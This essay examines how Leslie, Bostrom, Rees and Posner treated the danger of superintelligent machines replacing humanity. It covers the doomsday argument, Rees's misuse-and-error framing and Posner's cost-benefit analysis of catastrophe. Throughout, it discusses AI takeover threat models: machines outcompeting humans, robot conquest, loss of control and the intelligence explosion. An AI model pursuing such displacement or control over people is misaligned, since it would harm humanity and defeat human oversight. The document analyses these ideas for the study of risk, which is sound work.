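If the doomsday argument doesn't count machines alongside humans, it raises the probability that machines will replace us as much as that of any other early extinction. If it does count them, replacement becomes a long future in which we would be improbably early, so its probability falls sharply.

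Leslie's doubts about machine consciousness affect which column applies. If only conscious beings are observers, unconscious computers fall outside the reference class, and the doomsday argument raises the probability that they will replace us, which is the kind of replacement Leslie objected to. It lowers the probability of replacement by conscious machines, which he may have minded less.

Leslie did not draw this connection in the passages of *The End of the World* that Bostrom quotes. He suggested that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice of reference class. He wrote that the argument could still serve as an important warning about the next few centuries, because there was little chance in that time of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would lead people to call them human. Bostrom replied in 2002 that many who had studied the matter, including Drexler and Moravec,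 expected machines with human-level thought within the first half of the century.

Leslie's claim is narrower than the one Bostrom attacks. A computer could overtake us without containing anyone's transferred thoughts, and people might not call it human. Leslie could therefore consistently hold both that computers might replace us within a century and that they would not join the human series. But his test depends on what people would call the machines, and it is hard to see why a label should affect the probability of extinction.

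Leslie also argued that one may choose the reference class to suit the question. Someone estimating how many red balls are in an urn has to decide whether dark pink counts as red, and either decision will do as long as the calculation follows it. Similarly, Leslie thought it acceptable either to count descendants of "godlike intelligence" as human or to exclude them, since anyone who changed the class could adjust the prior probabilities to match.

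Bostrom accepted in 1996 that this solves part of the problem, but argued that the freedom to choose a class has limits. A class that includes oak trees is too wide, since you could not have been an oak, and a class of everyone born on or after your own birthday is too narrow, because you are bound to come first in it. You also can't adjust the priors to offset the choice of class, since the evidence about wars and plagues is the same whichever class you pick. This is a problem for Leslie because nobody can believe both of the probabilities the table gives for replacement, which are 19% on one choice of class and 0.05% on the other.

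Bostrom did not say which column is right. In 1996 he left open which thinking things count as observers, and in 2002 he held that the choice is partly subjective. He added that humans might become "posthumans" in a different class. The argument would then show only that the change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived. For Franceschi, similarly, the arrival of a more advanced human subspecies would make the end of our own less frightening. Leslie would have had to settle whether computers were conscious before taking the same comfort from them.

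The doomsday argument mattered particularly to transhumanists because it makes a galaxy full of enhanced descendants improbable, if those descendants are counted along with us. In *The Doomsday argument*, a July message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked readers to discuss the argument again because it was "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". On this subject, at least, transhumanists were taking ideas from Leslie.

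### The objection from possible people

The most direct objection to the argument is that your existence is also evidence. A world with more people offers more chances to exist, so being alive should lead you to expect many people. Bostrom calls this the self-indication axiom and credits Dieks with noticing in 1992 that it cancels the doomsday argument exactly. In the example with 200 billion and 100 trillion people, your existence makes the long history 500 times more likely relative to the short one, and your birth rank makes it 500 times less likely, so the probability of the short history stays at 5%. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, also argues that treating possible observers like actual ones avoids the doomsday conclusion. Who counts then no longer matters for AI, because replacement goes back to 1% in both columns of the table.

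Leslie replied that merely possible people don't find themselves anywhere. If God tossed a coin once and created ten people for heads and one for tails, being alive would, in Leslie's view, give you no reason to favour heads, since you could not have found yourself not existing. He would accept the larger group as more likely only if God tossed the coin many times, because there would then be actual people in groups of both sizes.

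This reply avoids the odd conclusion that we can learn how crowded the universe is just by noticing that we exist. But it may undermine Leslie's own argument. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a review in the London Review of Books, asks what would have happened to you if history had been short. If you could have had any birth rank in a long history, you would probably have been one of the later people, who would not exist in a short one. Your chance of existing would then depend on how many people there are, which Leslie denied. If instead you were certain to be among the early people either way, your birth rank is no likelier in a short history, so it gives you no evidence about how long history will be.

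When the reviewer pressed him on this in a public exchange, Leslie insisted that only the actual course of history matters, since you certainly exist in it and would still be exceptionally early if a vast population followed. The reviewer thought this assumed what Leslie had to prove, that the future is likely to make us typical. Leslie's rule of treating oneself as typical among actual people is at least coherent, but the lottery examples can't establish it, because in a lottery someone actually draws the tickets at random. Bostrom, surveying the dispute in 2002, judged that nobody had yet refuted the argument, though he believed it ultimately fails.

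## Rees in 2003: superintelligent machines in a book about misuse and error

Rees gave the doomsday argument only about six pages of *Our Final Century*. Campbell (2003), in a review also titled *Our Final Century*, reports that the argument did not entirely convince Rees, though he admitted that its flaw is hard to find. Rees was alarmed instead because he thought that new technology would soon let a few people do harm on a scale once possible only for states, and that they might do it by mistake as easily as by malice.

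Rees sets out his reasoning in the book's prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces. During the Cold War a handful of leaders could have destroyed civilisation, and deterrence relied on their being rational. Rees imagines that scientists might later create a "Doomsday machine" that ordinary citizens could set off. If millions of people could each do so independently, one person's irrational act or error could kill everyone.

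The number of people matters more here than their character. If each person with access to such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of setting it off in any year, deliberately or not, then the yearly chance of disaster is about 0.1% when a thousand people have access. It is 63% when a million do, even if they are no more malicious or careless than the thousand.

Rees doubted that the world would ever get that far. He compared getting there to building a very tall house of cards, which would fall before anyone could finish it. He thought that long before then, perhaps within a decade, some individuals would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time, without an organisation like al-Qaeda behind them. He added that even well-run institutions could have accidents, such as an escaped pathogen or "a devastating software error". As such events multiplied, society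 might corrode and regress.

### Where the machines appear

Rees gives superintelligent computers half a sentence in the prologue. He writes that engineered viruses could wipe out populations, that new techniques may change human character, and that "we may even one day be threatened" by runaway nanomachines or superintelligent computers. The words "even" and "one day" make the machines sound more remote than the viruses.

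The next chapter, "Technology Shock", opens with the headline statements that science may alter human beings themselves and that "a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever make". The second is very close to Good's sentence of 1965, but Good wrote of the last invention that humans *need* to make. Without "need", the sentence also fits a future in which no humans are left to invent anything. The headline also lacks Good's proviso about keeping the machine under control.

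Rees also gives machines a hopeful role. In the prologue, he imagines aliens watching the Earth and wondering whether the probes humans have launched will seed new life elsewhere. That life might spread through the Galaxy by way of exotic organisms, machines or signals. Elsewhere in *Our Final Hour*, he compares humans to the first sea creatures that crawled onto land. Their deaths would have put all later land animals at risk, and humans could similarly cut off an immense "post-human potential".

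Rees may therefore have minded replacement less than Leslie did, at least if it came gradually and peacefully. Leslie had asked whether our mechanical successors would be conscious. Rees does not raise this question in the prologue, but he quotes with approval the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who was not humbled by the size of the stars because they cannot think or love. By Ramsey's standard, a galaxy of intelligent machines that felt nothing would be little better than an empty one.

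The table of contents gives a rough idea of how much room AI could have had. In the American edition, "Technology Shock" covers both superintelligent machines and changes to human beings in sixteen pages. "Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error" is twenty pages long, "Perpetrators and Palliatives" twelve, and "Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager" twenty. Asteroids have their own ten-page chapter, but no chapter title mentions computers or robots.

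When Rees had less space, he left out the superintelligent machines. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, summarised the book for Times Higher Education two weeks before it appeared. He reused the sentence about engineered viruses and changes to human character, but left out the nanomachines and superintelligent computers that came next. He still warned of "bio" and "cyber" threats, meaning things an embittered loner might do. Machines appeared only as a way for life to spread through the galaxy. The publisher's description of the 2009 edition of Rees's *Our Final Hour* similarly omitted computers, though it named viruses, nanomachines and physics experiments.

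In *Our Fragile Future*, Vision's interview with him about the book, Rees called information technology benign. Asked about grounds for optimism, he argued that computers can improve people's lives without using up more raw materials. He could still have feared superintelligence in the distant future, but someone who thought of computing chiefly as a threat would probably have chosen a different example.

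### Good's phrase and Joy's essay

Rees told Vision that the book grew out of years of talks to students and others about arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. He was not an expert in many of the sciences involved, so he tried to quote people who were. His general concern about catastrophe therefore came from his own work on these issues, but he probably relied on others for his ideas about AI.

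Rees does not name the most likely sources of the idea in his prologue. He cites Ramsey and the novelist and astrophysicist Gregory Benford, and he begins the chapter "Technology Shock" with a lecture that H. G. Wells gave in 1902. None of these citations concerns thinking machines. The phrase "the last invention" in the headline is a better clue, since it traces back to Good. Rees may not have taken it directly from Good's paper, however, because Vinge had quoted Good's account of the intelligence explosion in his 1993 essay on the singularity, where many people met the idea. Only a debt to Vinge would affect the question of whether Rees was independent of the transhumanists.

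The closest parallel to Rees's main argument is Joy's (2000) essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that nuclear weapons had been hard to make because they required rare materials and closely guarded information, while chemical and biological weapons tended to need large-scale activities. But anyone with the right knowledge would be able to use genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, so individuals and small groups could abuse them or cause accidents. He thought this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would be worse than earlier kinds because organisms, nanomachines and robots, unlike bombs, might copy themselves.

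Rees makes nearly the same case in his prologue. He expects the new dangers to come from "individuals or small groups" rather than governments, and he asks how to balance the benefits of Joy's three technologies, "genetics, robotics, or nanotechnology", against the risk of utter disaster. Rees also had indirect links to Joy. *Wired* had published Joy's essay, and in 2002 Rees entered a prediction in a series of public bets that the magazine had launched. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whom Joy had consulted about his fears, created the Long Now Foundation, which lists the bet.

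Given these connections, Rees probably knew Joy's argument, but he could have reached much of it on his own. Someone who has lectured on arms control for years will naturally ask who might get hold of the next weapon. It is harder to explain in this way why Rees listed the same technologies as Joy, especially robotics, which had little to do with arms control or astronomy.

Joy's second argument, which he took from Kurzweil and Moravec, concerned robots themselves and did not require a malicious individual. In Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he found a passage on how people might come to depend on machines without deciding to. Because machines would make better decisions than people, people would leave more decisions to them. Eventually the systems would become too complex for anyone to manage, and switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy was disturbed to learn that Theodore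 Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written the passage, but he thought the reasoning had some merit.

In *Robot*, Moravec compared competition from robots to what happened when a land bridge joined North and South America. Within a few thousand years, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems had displaced nearly all the southern marsupials. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

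Rees develops Joy's argument about empowered individuals at length in the prologue, but not the argument about being outcompeted. This may be because superintelligent machines fit awkwardly into a book about misuse and error. A terrorist's use of a virus is misuse, and a laboratory's carelessness is error, but a machine that displaces us because it runs the economy better is neither. A loss of control could count as an error by the builders, but one would have to explain why competent people might make it and fail to correct it. Neither the half-sentence in the prologue nor the headline contains such an explanation.

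Rees had his own reasons to worry about misuse and reached conclusions that Joy shared, but on machines he seems to have passed on an idea that others had already worked out. Like the transhumanists, he thought that a vast posthuman future was at stake. He justified this by astronomy. The Sun has about six billion years left, so life's future could be longer than its past, and as a cosmologist he could have reached this view without the transhumanists.

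### What the 50 per cent measures

In the prologue, Rees gives "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of lasting until the end of the century. He told Vision that there was a 50% chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, but that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. His figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Leslie's 30% or 40%, which was for human extinction over five centuries.

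The book's packaging helped to confuse the end of civilisation with human extinction. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, gives the British subtitle as *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. Rees recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark after *Our Final Century*, but his publisher deleted it. Several reviewers reported the odds correctly. King (2003), in *Worst possible scenarios*, told readers of The Spectator that humankind had no more than a 50-50 chance of surviving another hundred years. Rees's own text makes the mistake easy, since he moves straight from the fate of "our present civilisation" to the possibility of a universe without life.

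Rees did not calculate his 50-50 odds. He told Vision that they indicated how open-minded he was about whether things would go well or badly, so they seem to express uncertainty more than a forecast. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called them "pretty much guesswork", because of the nature of the dangers. However, they are less extreme than they sound, since a constant risk of 0.7% a year is enough to produce a 50% chance of disaster by 2100. Rees pointed out that modest yearly risks add up over decades, and that some experts put the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War as high as 50%.

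A machine takeover before 2100 would certainly be a large enough setback to count towards Rees's odds, but he would very likely have given the same figure if he had never heard of superintelligence. When he defended it against the charge of pessimism in the Vision interview, he referred to the growing power of individuals and small groups and did not mention machines.

Campbell noticed that Rees offered the "rather dubious comfort" that if the short-term fears came true, technology would never advance far enough for supercomputers to take over. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an earlier disaster that permanently stops such machines from being built, and a 10% chance that they would take over if no such disaster happened. The overall chance of a takeover is then 5%. Preventing every earlier disaster would double it to 10%. Success against bioterrorism would thus make AI a larger part of the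 remaining danger, which is a reason to prepare for both.

### The bet on a biological disaster

Rees's bet is better evidence of what worried him most. In 2002 he staked $1,000 on the prediction that by 2020 "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes this wording from the book. He told the South China Morning Post, in *doomsday prophet places bet against odds*, that he expected to win but hoped to lose.

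The formal terms differed slightly. According to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*, a single event had to cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. "Casualties" is broader than deaths, since it can include people who only fall ill. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against Rees in 2017, for a stake of $400.

Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would suffer bombings and sabotage daily. Past biological attacks had also been small. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. If Pinker is right, the chance that a given person will misuse a weapon is far below one in a million. At one in a billion, a million people with access would produce a yearly risk of 0.1%, compared with 63% in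 the earlier example. But his argument doesn't apply to accidents, such as the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons facility that killed 66 people.

Covid-19 made the bet very hard to settle. The pandemic killed far more than a million people, but Rees could win only if it had begun with an error or an attack. In June 2021, as the last possible six-month period was ending, the New Statesman published *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) with the question of whether it was time to decide a winner. The bet was still unsettled three and a half years later. Ridley (2024) reported in The Spectator that the loser would pay $400 to charity at the end of December 2024. He expected Rees to pay, and thought this would probably be the wrong result.

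The bet is clear evidence that Rees was worried about biology in 2002, but weaker evidence of how he ranked AI over the whole century. It covered only dangers that could strike by 2020, and Rees expected any machine takeover to come much later. He also could not have collected winnings from a bet on the end of humanity. He chose the danger he thought most urgent, which may not have been the one he thought would do the most harm if it happened.

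### Grey goo and the tiny chance of total loss

Reviewers said little about superintelligent machines. Turney listed super-intelligent robots as a threat alongside genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology, but said biology alarmed Rees most because engineered viruses were closer to reality. Campbell mentioned supercomputers only to say how remote they were. King and New York Press, in *Smile!*, discussed nanotechnology but not AI. Tickell, a former diplomat who had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity, discussed neither.

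Grey goo attracted more argument. The physicist Robert Park attacked the idea in *End of the world?*, a review published in Issues in Science and Technology in autumn 2003. He wrote that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that they have not consumed the Earth in billions of years because they run out of food. They can't be made out of just anything, and they have no wings or legs to reach more food. Park thought artificial replicators would meet the same limits, and put the threat at zero.

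Park's argument works well against replicators that resemble bacteria, but King describes the nanomachines in Rees's scenario as "more omnivorous than any bacterium". Park would need to show that nobody could build a machine with a broader diet or better transport than evolution has produced. His analogy makes such a machine seem less likely, since evolution has had a very long time to produce these abilities, but it doesn't rule one out.

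The same kind of appeal to nature is much less comforting about superintelligent machines. Bacteria have never eaten the world, but abler competitors have often driven out other species, as they did Moravec's marsupials. Humans have driven out many other animals, largely by being cleverer. A reader who uses Park's method to dismiss grey goo, because nature offers no example of it, should therefore take replacement by a more intelligent rival somewhat more seriously.

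Rees conceded that the odds of grey goo were remote. But Park reports that he answered people who found his scenarios far-fetched by comparing the problem to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. To evaluate a risk, one multiplies its probability by the number of people it would kill, so even a tiny probability matters if the risk might kill everyone.

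About six billion people were alive in 2003. Rees told the South China Morning Post that the odds against a disaster in a particle accelerator were a billion to one or longer, which gives an expected loss of six lives at most. An even chance of a biological disaster that kills a million people gives an expected loss of 500,000. For a takeover by machines that kills everyone, the expected loss is above 500,000 if the probability exceeds one in 12,000. By Rees's method, a quite small chance of such a takeover would therefore outweigh the disaster he bet on, even without counting the future generations who mattered so much to him.

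Rees could reply that urgency matters too. In 2003 people knew many ways to reduce the danger from pathogens, such as controlling access to them, but far fewer ways to reduce the danger from machines that did not exist. That is a good reason to work on biology first, but not to leave superintelligence out of a summary of the century's dangers.

The multiplication has a weakness, because it also applies to benefits. Park objected that excessive caution can also do harm. If HIV had appeared a decade earlier, doctors could not have identified the infection before patients developed AIDS. Only advanced technology could deflect an asteroid. Good had gone further and claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Suppose that such a machine has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity but a one-in-5,000 chance of saving it from some other form of extinction.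 Rees's method then favours building it. When both probabilities are guesses, the answer depends entirely on which guess is larger, and the size of the catastrophe does not help to settle it.

Park also complained that anyone with enough imagination can find a route to disaster in almost any experiment. If every such story counts, Pascal's wager forbids nearly everything. Separating a serious possibility from an idle one requires some evidence. Superintelligent machines at least had a proposed mechanism, Good's intelligence explosion, and forecasts from people who knew the field. Moravec expected robots with human abilities in the 2030s. He could have been badly wrong, but a reader who gave his forecast even a one-in-ten chance was no longer dealing with the minute probabilities the wager is designed for.

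In the prologue, Rees suggests that accelerator accidents are very unlikely, but he does not say this of superintelligence. After naming the nanomachines and computers, he turns to the accidents and writes that "these latter scenarios may be exceedingly unlikely". Park quotes the sentence without the word "latter", just after discussing grey goo, so it seems to cover nanotechnology too. Turney similarly described most of the dangers as "zero-infinity" risks, with a very small chance of something terrible. Rees had called some of the new threats conjectural, meaning that nobody yet knew how likely they were, but his reviewers tended to read this as improbable.

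Rees's remedies confirm how little superintelligent machines mattered to the book's practical argument. According to Campbell, his main suggestion was that people may have to accept far more intrusive surveillance. Turney adds that Rees wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor, and New York Press mentions arms control and better protection for Russia's nuclear arsenal. Rees also considered slowing down dangerous research, but Campbell explains that this is difficult because nobody can foresee major advances or their uses. Surveillance might catch a loner growing a virus at home, but it would do much less about a superintelligent machine that a respected laboratory was building openly and with good intentions.

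## Posner in 2004: superintelligent robots listed, then left out of the calculation

Rees had argued that a remote danger can still matter if one multiplies its probability by an enormous number of deaths. Posner did a similar multiplication in dollars, so that he could compare a danger with the cost of preventing it. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* he worked through four risks this way. He left out intelligent machines, although he had described the danger. Superintelligent robots, he wrote, may "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", and might use mind control to prevent any revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. Rosen (2004) quoted the sentence in *Risky Business*, a review for Slate, and listed the robots beside asteroids, global warming, grey goo and bioterrorism.

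### Robots among the scientific accidents

Posner divided catastrophes into four classes: natural ones, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made ones such as global warming, and intentional ones such as bioterrorism. In *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), a review in a Miami law journal, Stone says Posner discussed AI as a scientific accident, along with particle accelerators, grey goo and genetically modified organisms. Stone's page references for AI are all to pages 41 and 42 of a book with 265 pages of text.

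According to Stone, Posner based his reasoning on two comparisons. Genetically modified salmon might escape and outcompete native fish, and robots might one day outcompete humans in the same way. Posner also regarded chess as a model of war. IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and Posner thought robots "several generations from now" might be able to beat any nation in a war.

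These comparisons involve different dangers. A modified salmon may displace its wild relatives simply by taking more of the food and leaving more offspring. Robots could displace humans in the same way, without any hostility, if they competed for the same resources and could multiply. Moravec's story of the northern mammals and the southern marsupials is another example of this kind of displacement. But an army of robots that conquers a nation, or a robot that keeps people in a zoo, needs either orders or an aim of its own.

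A robot conquest ordered by a hostile government would be a deliberate attack, which belongs with bioterrorism in Posner's scheme. It would be an accident only if the builders did not intend it. By calling AI a scientific accident, Posner came closer to the control problem than Leslie had with voluntary replacement, or Rees with misuse. But Stone's summary does not explain how competent builders would lose control of their robots, or why they could not regain it.

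Posner admitted that chess is an imperfect model of war, since it has a limited number of moves and no shortage of resources. Stone added that both chess players can see the whole board, while commanders have to guess what the enemy is doing. He thought poker was a better comparison, and noted that programs were still far from challenging an expert at the no-limit game, though they have since beaten professionals at it.

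Posner also held that software, not hardware, was the obstacle to a computer with the abilities of a human brain. Moravec had based his forecast of human-level robots by 2040 largely on the growth of computing power, but faster hardware does not supply the necessary program. If Posner was right, nobody can predict from processor speeds when the danger might arrive. It might come later than Moravec expected, or much sooner.

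Stone thought Posner had overestimated the difficulty. He cited the mathematician Alan Turing, who argued that a computer could emulate every feature of the brain relevant to thought, and he cited Moravec's dates. Neither is a complete answer to Posner. If Turing was right, a suitable program is possible, but we cannot infer from this how long people will take to write it. Moravec's dates depend on the hardware trend, which Posner considered the wrong thing to measure.

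It is unclear which writers on AI Posner relied on. He had certainly read Rees, because he quotes *Our Final Hour* on how an accelerator might destroy the Earth, so he could have read about superintelligent machines there. The reviewers do not name Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy or Leslie as his source for the robots, but this is weak evidence that he didn't use them. The book has 706 notes, according to The Complete Review's *Catastrophe*, and no reviewer would go through them all.

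Posner's debt to fiction is clearer. Rosen reports that Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* (2003), about human extinction in a world of uncontrolled technology, inspired the book. Mises Daily's *Posner’s Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile review, lists *The Matrix* and *Terminator 3* among the works Posner cites. The reviewer also noticed that he drew on science fiction himself while blaming it for making people think of catastrophes as mere stories. Novels and films gave him a way into the subject other than transhumanism, though they could give him little reason to expect the robot rule they depicted.

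### The price of extinction

Posner's method starts with the value of a life, which economists infer from the payment people demand for accepting a small risk. If someone wants $7,000 to accept a one-in-1,000 chance of death, dividing the payment by the risk gives a value of $7 million. Posner took about $7 million as the average estimate in the literature. He argued that the figure should be far lower for extremely unlikely disasters, because people accept very small risks for very small benefits. For the least likely catastrophes, he used $50,000 a life.

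His main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where physicists smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a clump of particles that converts the matter it touches into more of itself. In the worst case, the whole Earth would shrink to a dense sphere about 100 metres across. Posner calculated the expected cost of this as follows:

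1. He doubled the world's population of six billion, as a rough allowance for future generations, and multiplied the twelve billion by $50,000. This made the cost of extinction $600 trillion.
2. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that the annual probability of the disaster was one in ten million. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year.
3. He added up the losses over the collider's ten-year life, discounting them at 3% a year, so that later losses count for less. The total was about $500 million.
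4. He added this to the collider's ordinary costs and compared the result with its benefits.

| Item | Present value |
|---|---|
| Construction | $0.6 billion |
| Running costs of $130 million a year | $1.1 billion |
| Expected cost of extinction | $0.5 billion |
| **All costs** | **$2.2 billion** |
| Benefits of $250 million a year | $2.1 billion |

The collider produces a gain of $400 million if the risk of extinction is left out of the calculation, but a loss of $100 million if it is included. Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily.

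On these figures, the project breaks even when the annual probability of disaster is about one in 12 million. Posner used one in ten million, so a slightly lower estimate would have reversed his verdict. As Rosen points out, Posner acknowledged that his figures were arbitrary.

Scientists' estimates were much further apart. In *The Big One*, a review in the Journal of Economic Literature, Parson (2007) gives the upper limits that two teams of physicists had calculated. The CERN team put the probability at no more than one in 500 million a year. The Brookhaven team's main figure was one in 500,000, with alternatives of one in 50,000 and one in 500 billion. Parson found that the expected cost of extinction over ten years falls to $10,000 with the lowest of these limits. The same arithmetic gives about $100 billion with the highest.

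Posner's total also includes the $600 million spent on construction, which makes it a reasonable test of whether to build RHIC but a poor one of whether to close it. By 2004 RHIC had been running for four years, and closing it would not recover that money. Without the construction cost, each year of operation yields $250 million in benefits, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in expected losses from extinction. That leaves a gain of $60 million a year, so the collider should stay open.

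### Working backwards from what society spends

For some catastrophes, Posner had no probability he was willing to use, so he worked backwards with what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided society's annual spending on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. He argued that if the real probability is much higher, society is probably spending too little.

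Posner applied this method to bioterrorism, imagining an attack that killed 100 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the loss comes to $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to allow for other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which implies a probability of one in 500,000. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report of a talk he gave in Washington, he asserted that the true probability was much higher but did not say how much higher.

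Parson observes that Posner chose one risk from each of his four classes to analyze in full. The table gives the assumptions behind each analysis, as Stone, Parson and Reason report them.

| Risk | Assumed loss | Annual spending on prevention | Implied annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $3 quadrillion | $3.9 million | 1 in 769 million |
| Accelerator accident | $600 trillion | None | Zero |
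| Abrupt global warming | $66.6 trillion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 39,000 |
| Bioterrorist attack on the United States | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 |

The result for the asteroid strike is the most convincing. A British task force had estimated the annual probability of such a strike at one in 250,000, about 3,000 times the implied figure. Posner gave the implied probability of abrupt warming as one in 388,000, but Parson found that an arithmetic error had made this figure ten times too small. Posner discussed abrupt warming again in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008).

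Oddly, the table also puts the cost of a quarter of humanity dying at five times the cost of everyone dying, because Posner valued each life at $2 million in the asteroid case and only $50,000 in the accelerator case. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the lower figure persuasive. People do ignore many tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded. Conquest by robots seems to be all three, so the $50,000 figure might not apply to it even if Posner was right about how people treat ordinary small risks.

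### Why Posner left the robots out

In Parson's paraphrase, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. He treated grey goo the same way. Stone explains that Posner thought nanotechnology was far enough in the future that people could wait to respond until they knew enough about it.

At the 3% annual interest rate Posner used for RHIC, a risk's distance in time is little reason to neglect it. A loss forty years away counts for about 31% of the same loss today, which reduces his $600 trillion to $184 trillion. That is still almost three times the loss he assumed for abrupt global warming.

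The chance to learn more is a better reason to wait. A safeguard designed in 2004 for the machines of 2044 might have been useless, and the money could have bought a better one later. But waiting is wise only if there is enough warning of the danger and people can still act when the warning comes. In Good's intelligence explosion, machines would quickly go from seeming manageable to being unmanageable. An army of robots that no nation could defeat would be a point of no return. Posner himself wanted to tax greenhouse gas emissions before scientists had settled how dangerous warming was, partly because the climate might also pass such a point.

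Posner may have left AI out of his calculation partly because of how he chose his examples. He analysed one risk from each class, and used the RHIC particle accelerator to represent scientific accidents. It suited his purpose because it had a budget, a planned lifespan and published estimates of its risk. AI research had no single machine that a government could switch off, and nobody had added up its costs and benefits.

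Peter McCluskey, a stock market speculator who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, suggested another explanation in January 2005. In *Catastrophe* (McCluskey 2005), he praised the book as a thorough survey of threats to civilisation but was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI". He guessed that Posner had passed over the subject because it was mainly an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve, so an expert in law and economics could do little about it.

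The guess fits the control problem, since no law can supply a method for giving a machine the right aims, but it explains Posner's choices less convincingly. Deflecting an asteroid is also an engineering problem, but Posner still asked whether governments should spend more on finding asteroids and learning how to divert them. He could likewise have asked whether governments should pay for research on controlling intelligent machines. Law can also forbid people to build a dangerous machine until engineers know how to make it safe.

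Posner even proposed an institution that could have done this, which Rosen describes as a federal board with the power to forbid research that poses an "undue risk" to human survival. Stone lists two more of Posner's proposals as remedies for AI, that law students should show some competence in science and that a special court should hear scientific cases. Posner intended all three proposals for scientific risks in general, so they show that his system covered AI, but not that he considered it an urgent risk.

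The marketing of Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) gives a small hint of the standing of the robot risk. The publisher's description of the hardback ends a list of possible extinction events with "even conquest by superintelligent robots". The paperback's description at the bookseller Powell's keeps the asteroids, nanomachines, smallpox and accelerators but omits the robots. Publishers choose such lists to sell books, and the robots may have made this book harder to take seriously.

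### Whether the method could have handled AI

Bostrom had written in *Existential Risks* (2002) that existential risks have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. Posner's method was ordinary risk management with some adjustments for extreme cases. AI would have been a harder test of it than asteroids, because nobody agreed on the probability, nobody had estimated the cost of a precaution, and giving up the technology would have meant losing large benefits.

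The missing probability was the least serious of these. Posner had none for bioterrorism either, and he used inverse cost-benefit analysis to get round this. If people in 2004 were spending $1 million a year on keeping future machines under control, dividing that by $600 trillion would give an implied probability of one in 600 million a year. By Posner's reasoning, anyone who thought the danger much more likely than that would have had to conclude that society was spending too little. His general views support the same conclusion. He gave no number for the overall danger of catastrophe, but Bostrom (2009) reports that he rated it "significant".

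But the result depends on what counts as spending. Reason's reporter on the Washington talk objected that Posner had counted only money meant specifically for biodefence. Military intelligence and ordinary medical research also protect people from engineered diseases. The reporter guessed that, with these included, Americans were already spending enough to match a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The same problem would arise with AI, because research on reliable software might help people control a superintelligent machine or might help them build one sooner.

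McCluskey also thought Posner had dismissed information markets too quickly. In these markets people bet on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of probability. No market could pay out on human extinction, but people could bet on steps towards intelligent machines, and the prices would at least have tested Posner's belief that the danger was decades away.

The lack of a priced precaution is more damaging. Even a terrible danger is not worth spending money on if the money does nothing to reduce it. Parson put this mathematically. Let *E* be annual spending on prevention, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *P* its annual probability, and suppose that spending reduces the probability according to

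*P* = *kE*<sup>−*a*</sup>

where *k* is a constant and *a* measures how well the spending works. If *a* is 1, spending 1% more cuts the probability by about 1%. Society does best when it minimises *E* + *PL*, the cost of prevention plus the expected loss, and this happens when

*E* ÷ *L* = *aP*

Posner compared *E* ÷ *L* with *P*, which is exactly right only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.01, the right amount to spend is a hundredth of the expected loss. If no precaution works, *a* is zero and the right amount to spend is also zero. Parson was willing to forgive this because Posner used the comparison only for very rough judgements, where the numbers were far apart. For asteroids, people could also name a precaution that would help, such as new telescopes to track them.

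Nobody could have said in 2004 what *a* was for AI. Suppose the annual chance of a robot conquest was one in two million, which makes the expected loss $300 million a year. A research programme that cost $10 million a year would be worth $30 million a year if it reduced the danger by a tenth, but only $3 million if it reduced the danger by a hundredth. Posner's comparison would justify more spending in both cases.

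Stopping all AI research would be the equivalent of closing RHIC, but would lose far greater benefits. Suppose those benefits were worth $100 billion a year. At $2 million a life, the value Posner used for the asteroid, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion, and a halt would be justified if it removed an annual risk greater than one in 240,000. At $50,000 a life, the risk would have to be above one in 6,000. Posner meant the lower value only for risks below about one in a million, so under his own rule the higher one applies here. But Parson's criticism of that rule matters a great deal here, because the choice between the two values changes the threshold fortyfold.

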